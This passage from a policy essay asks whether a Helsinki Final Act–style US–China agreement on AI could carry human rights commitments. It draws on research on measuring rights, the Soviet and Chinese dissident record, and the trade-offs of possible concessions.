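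Christopher Fariss questioned the data in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014). Most scores come from the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department, whose staff have become better at finding abuses and stricter in judging them. If police tortured 100 prisoners in 1980 and monitors found 20, then tortured 50 in 2000 and monitors found 30, the country's score would get worse even though torture had halved. Fariss combined thirteen measures in a model that allowed for rising standards, and found that countries that had ratified the torture convention treated people better. David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov replied in 2018 that the improvement he found over time depends heavily on records of mass killing, and on assuming that the standards behind those records stayed the same.

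The four studies disagree partly about method and partly about which countries to emphasise. None of them gives much reason to expect quick results from a secure one-party state's signature. The Soviet record fits Simmons better than the others, since promises that had done little under Brezhnev became useful when the political system began to open.

### What Beijing might accept in return

No author appears to have proposed a Helsinki model for AI. Badalassi and Snyder mention attempts to copy the conference in the Mediterranean and Northeast Asia, but those concerned regional security. A Helsinki-style bargain between the United States and China over AI is therefore hypothetical, and no government or campaign is known to support one.

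Such a bargain would need a concession that Beijing wanted badly and Washington could accept, like the promise on frontiers that Moscow won in 1975. The table lists four candidates. Their drawbacks are judgements, since nobody has negotiated over any of the four.

| Possible concession | Why Beijing might want it | Cost to Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Looser chip controls | Chinese companies could train larger models | High, because it would shrink the American lead |
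| A promise not to use AI to interfere in China's political system | It would answer a fear that China's 2023 Initiative already expresses | Low at first, but Beijing could cite it against American chatbots and broadcasts |
| Help with testing dangerous models | Chinese research on frontier safety is newer | Moderate, because some tests reveal how to build what they look for |
| Public recognition as an equal in setting AI rules | Status at home and abroad | Low in practice, but unpopular in Congress |

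The non-interference promise is closest to the Helsinki Final Act. An AI agreement could include, for example, the sentence "Neither party shall use AI to interfere in the other's political system," followed by "Each party shall respect privacy and free expression in its own use of AI." A third sentence could give them equal weight. The two governments would disagree about what the text meant, as the Helsinki signatories did after 1975, but each could sign it.

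Help with testing looks more useful for safety. The Carnegie Endowment points out that technical research on frontier safety is more established in the United States, and considers exchanges on testing among the most valuable possible results of the talks. But withholding that help until China accepted a rights clause would be risky, because Americans also benefit if Chinese laboratories test their models well.

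The main weakness of the comparison is the difference in bargaining power. In the 1970s the Soviet Union wanted the conference more than the West did, so the West could ask for human rights commitments in return. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), the major powers are starting to agree about the most catastrophic dangers. If the U.S. and China both want to reduce those dangers, neither can easily demand concessions from the other in return for taking part.

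More direct pressure has a poor record. The Jackson–Vanik amendment, a US law of January 1975, denied normal tariffs to communist countries that restricted emigration. The Soviet Union cancelled its trade agreement with the United States in response. It let about 35,000 Jews leave in 1973 but only about 13,000 in 1975, though the law was not the only cause of the drop. Andrade argues in his China Focus essay that no amount of economic pain will make a state give up an interest it considers existential, so a demand has to be small enough for the other side to accept. The Chinese Communist Party probably regards control of political speech as such an interest. It might more easily accept a clause on discrimination or on children's data, which its own AI documents already cover.

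### Whether people in China could use the text

Chinese citizens have already tried citing their government's rights promises. In December 2008 more than 300 writers, lawyers and others published Charter 08, modelled on Charter 77. Charter 08 reminded the government that it had signed the two main UN human rights covenants. A court sentenced Liu Xiaobo, who helped write the charter, to eleven years in prison. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in custody in 2017.

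Conditions have since become harder. Since 2017, foreign campaign groups have had to register with the police and have an approved Chinese sponsor to work in China, so there are few of the outside links that Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found helpful. Police can also use AI to find the members of a group like Orlov's before it writes its first report. China's leaders have studied the Soviet collapse closely, so they are unlikely to underestimate a rights clause as Brezhnev did. A 2013 party document warned officials against the promotion of "universal values" and civil society.

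Campaigners abroad, not just official inspectors, can test an open Chinese model for censorship and publish its answers without putting anyone in China at risk, an advantage Orlov lacked. Evidence of police surveillance would still depend on leaked documents and witnesses who risk arrest.

The Final Act was one text in six languages. Both governments would also have to publish the same text of any such clause, because Chinese readers could not hold their government to an AI promise if they had only separate accounts like those of September 2026.

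### Whether Washington would ask

European governments and neutrals did most of the work on rights in the 1970s, and none of them takes part in the AI dialogue. Werbach expects the Trump administration's dismissal of global AI governance to increase Chinese influence in international organisations, so moving the subject to the UN might produce even weaker wording.

A rights clause would also apply to the United States. Badalassi and Snyder note that the NAACP, the largest American civil rights group, and campaigners for more liberal immigration laws used the Helsinki principles against their own government. American campaigners could use a promise on AI and privacy the same way, for instance if a federal agency bought software to track protesters. Some officials would see that as a reason to leave the clause out.

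Gerald Ford signed the Act despite Kissinger's low opinion of its third basket, and seventeen months later Carter took office and made human rights central to his dealings with Moscow. An administration that thought a rights clause was harmless could likewise agree to one that its successor took seriously. Chinese negotiators know this history, so they would probably demand more in return for such a clause than the current American government's lack of interest in it would suggest.
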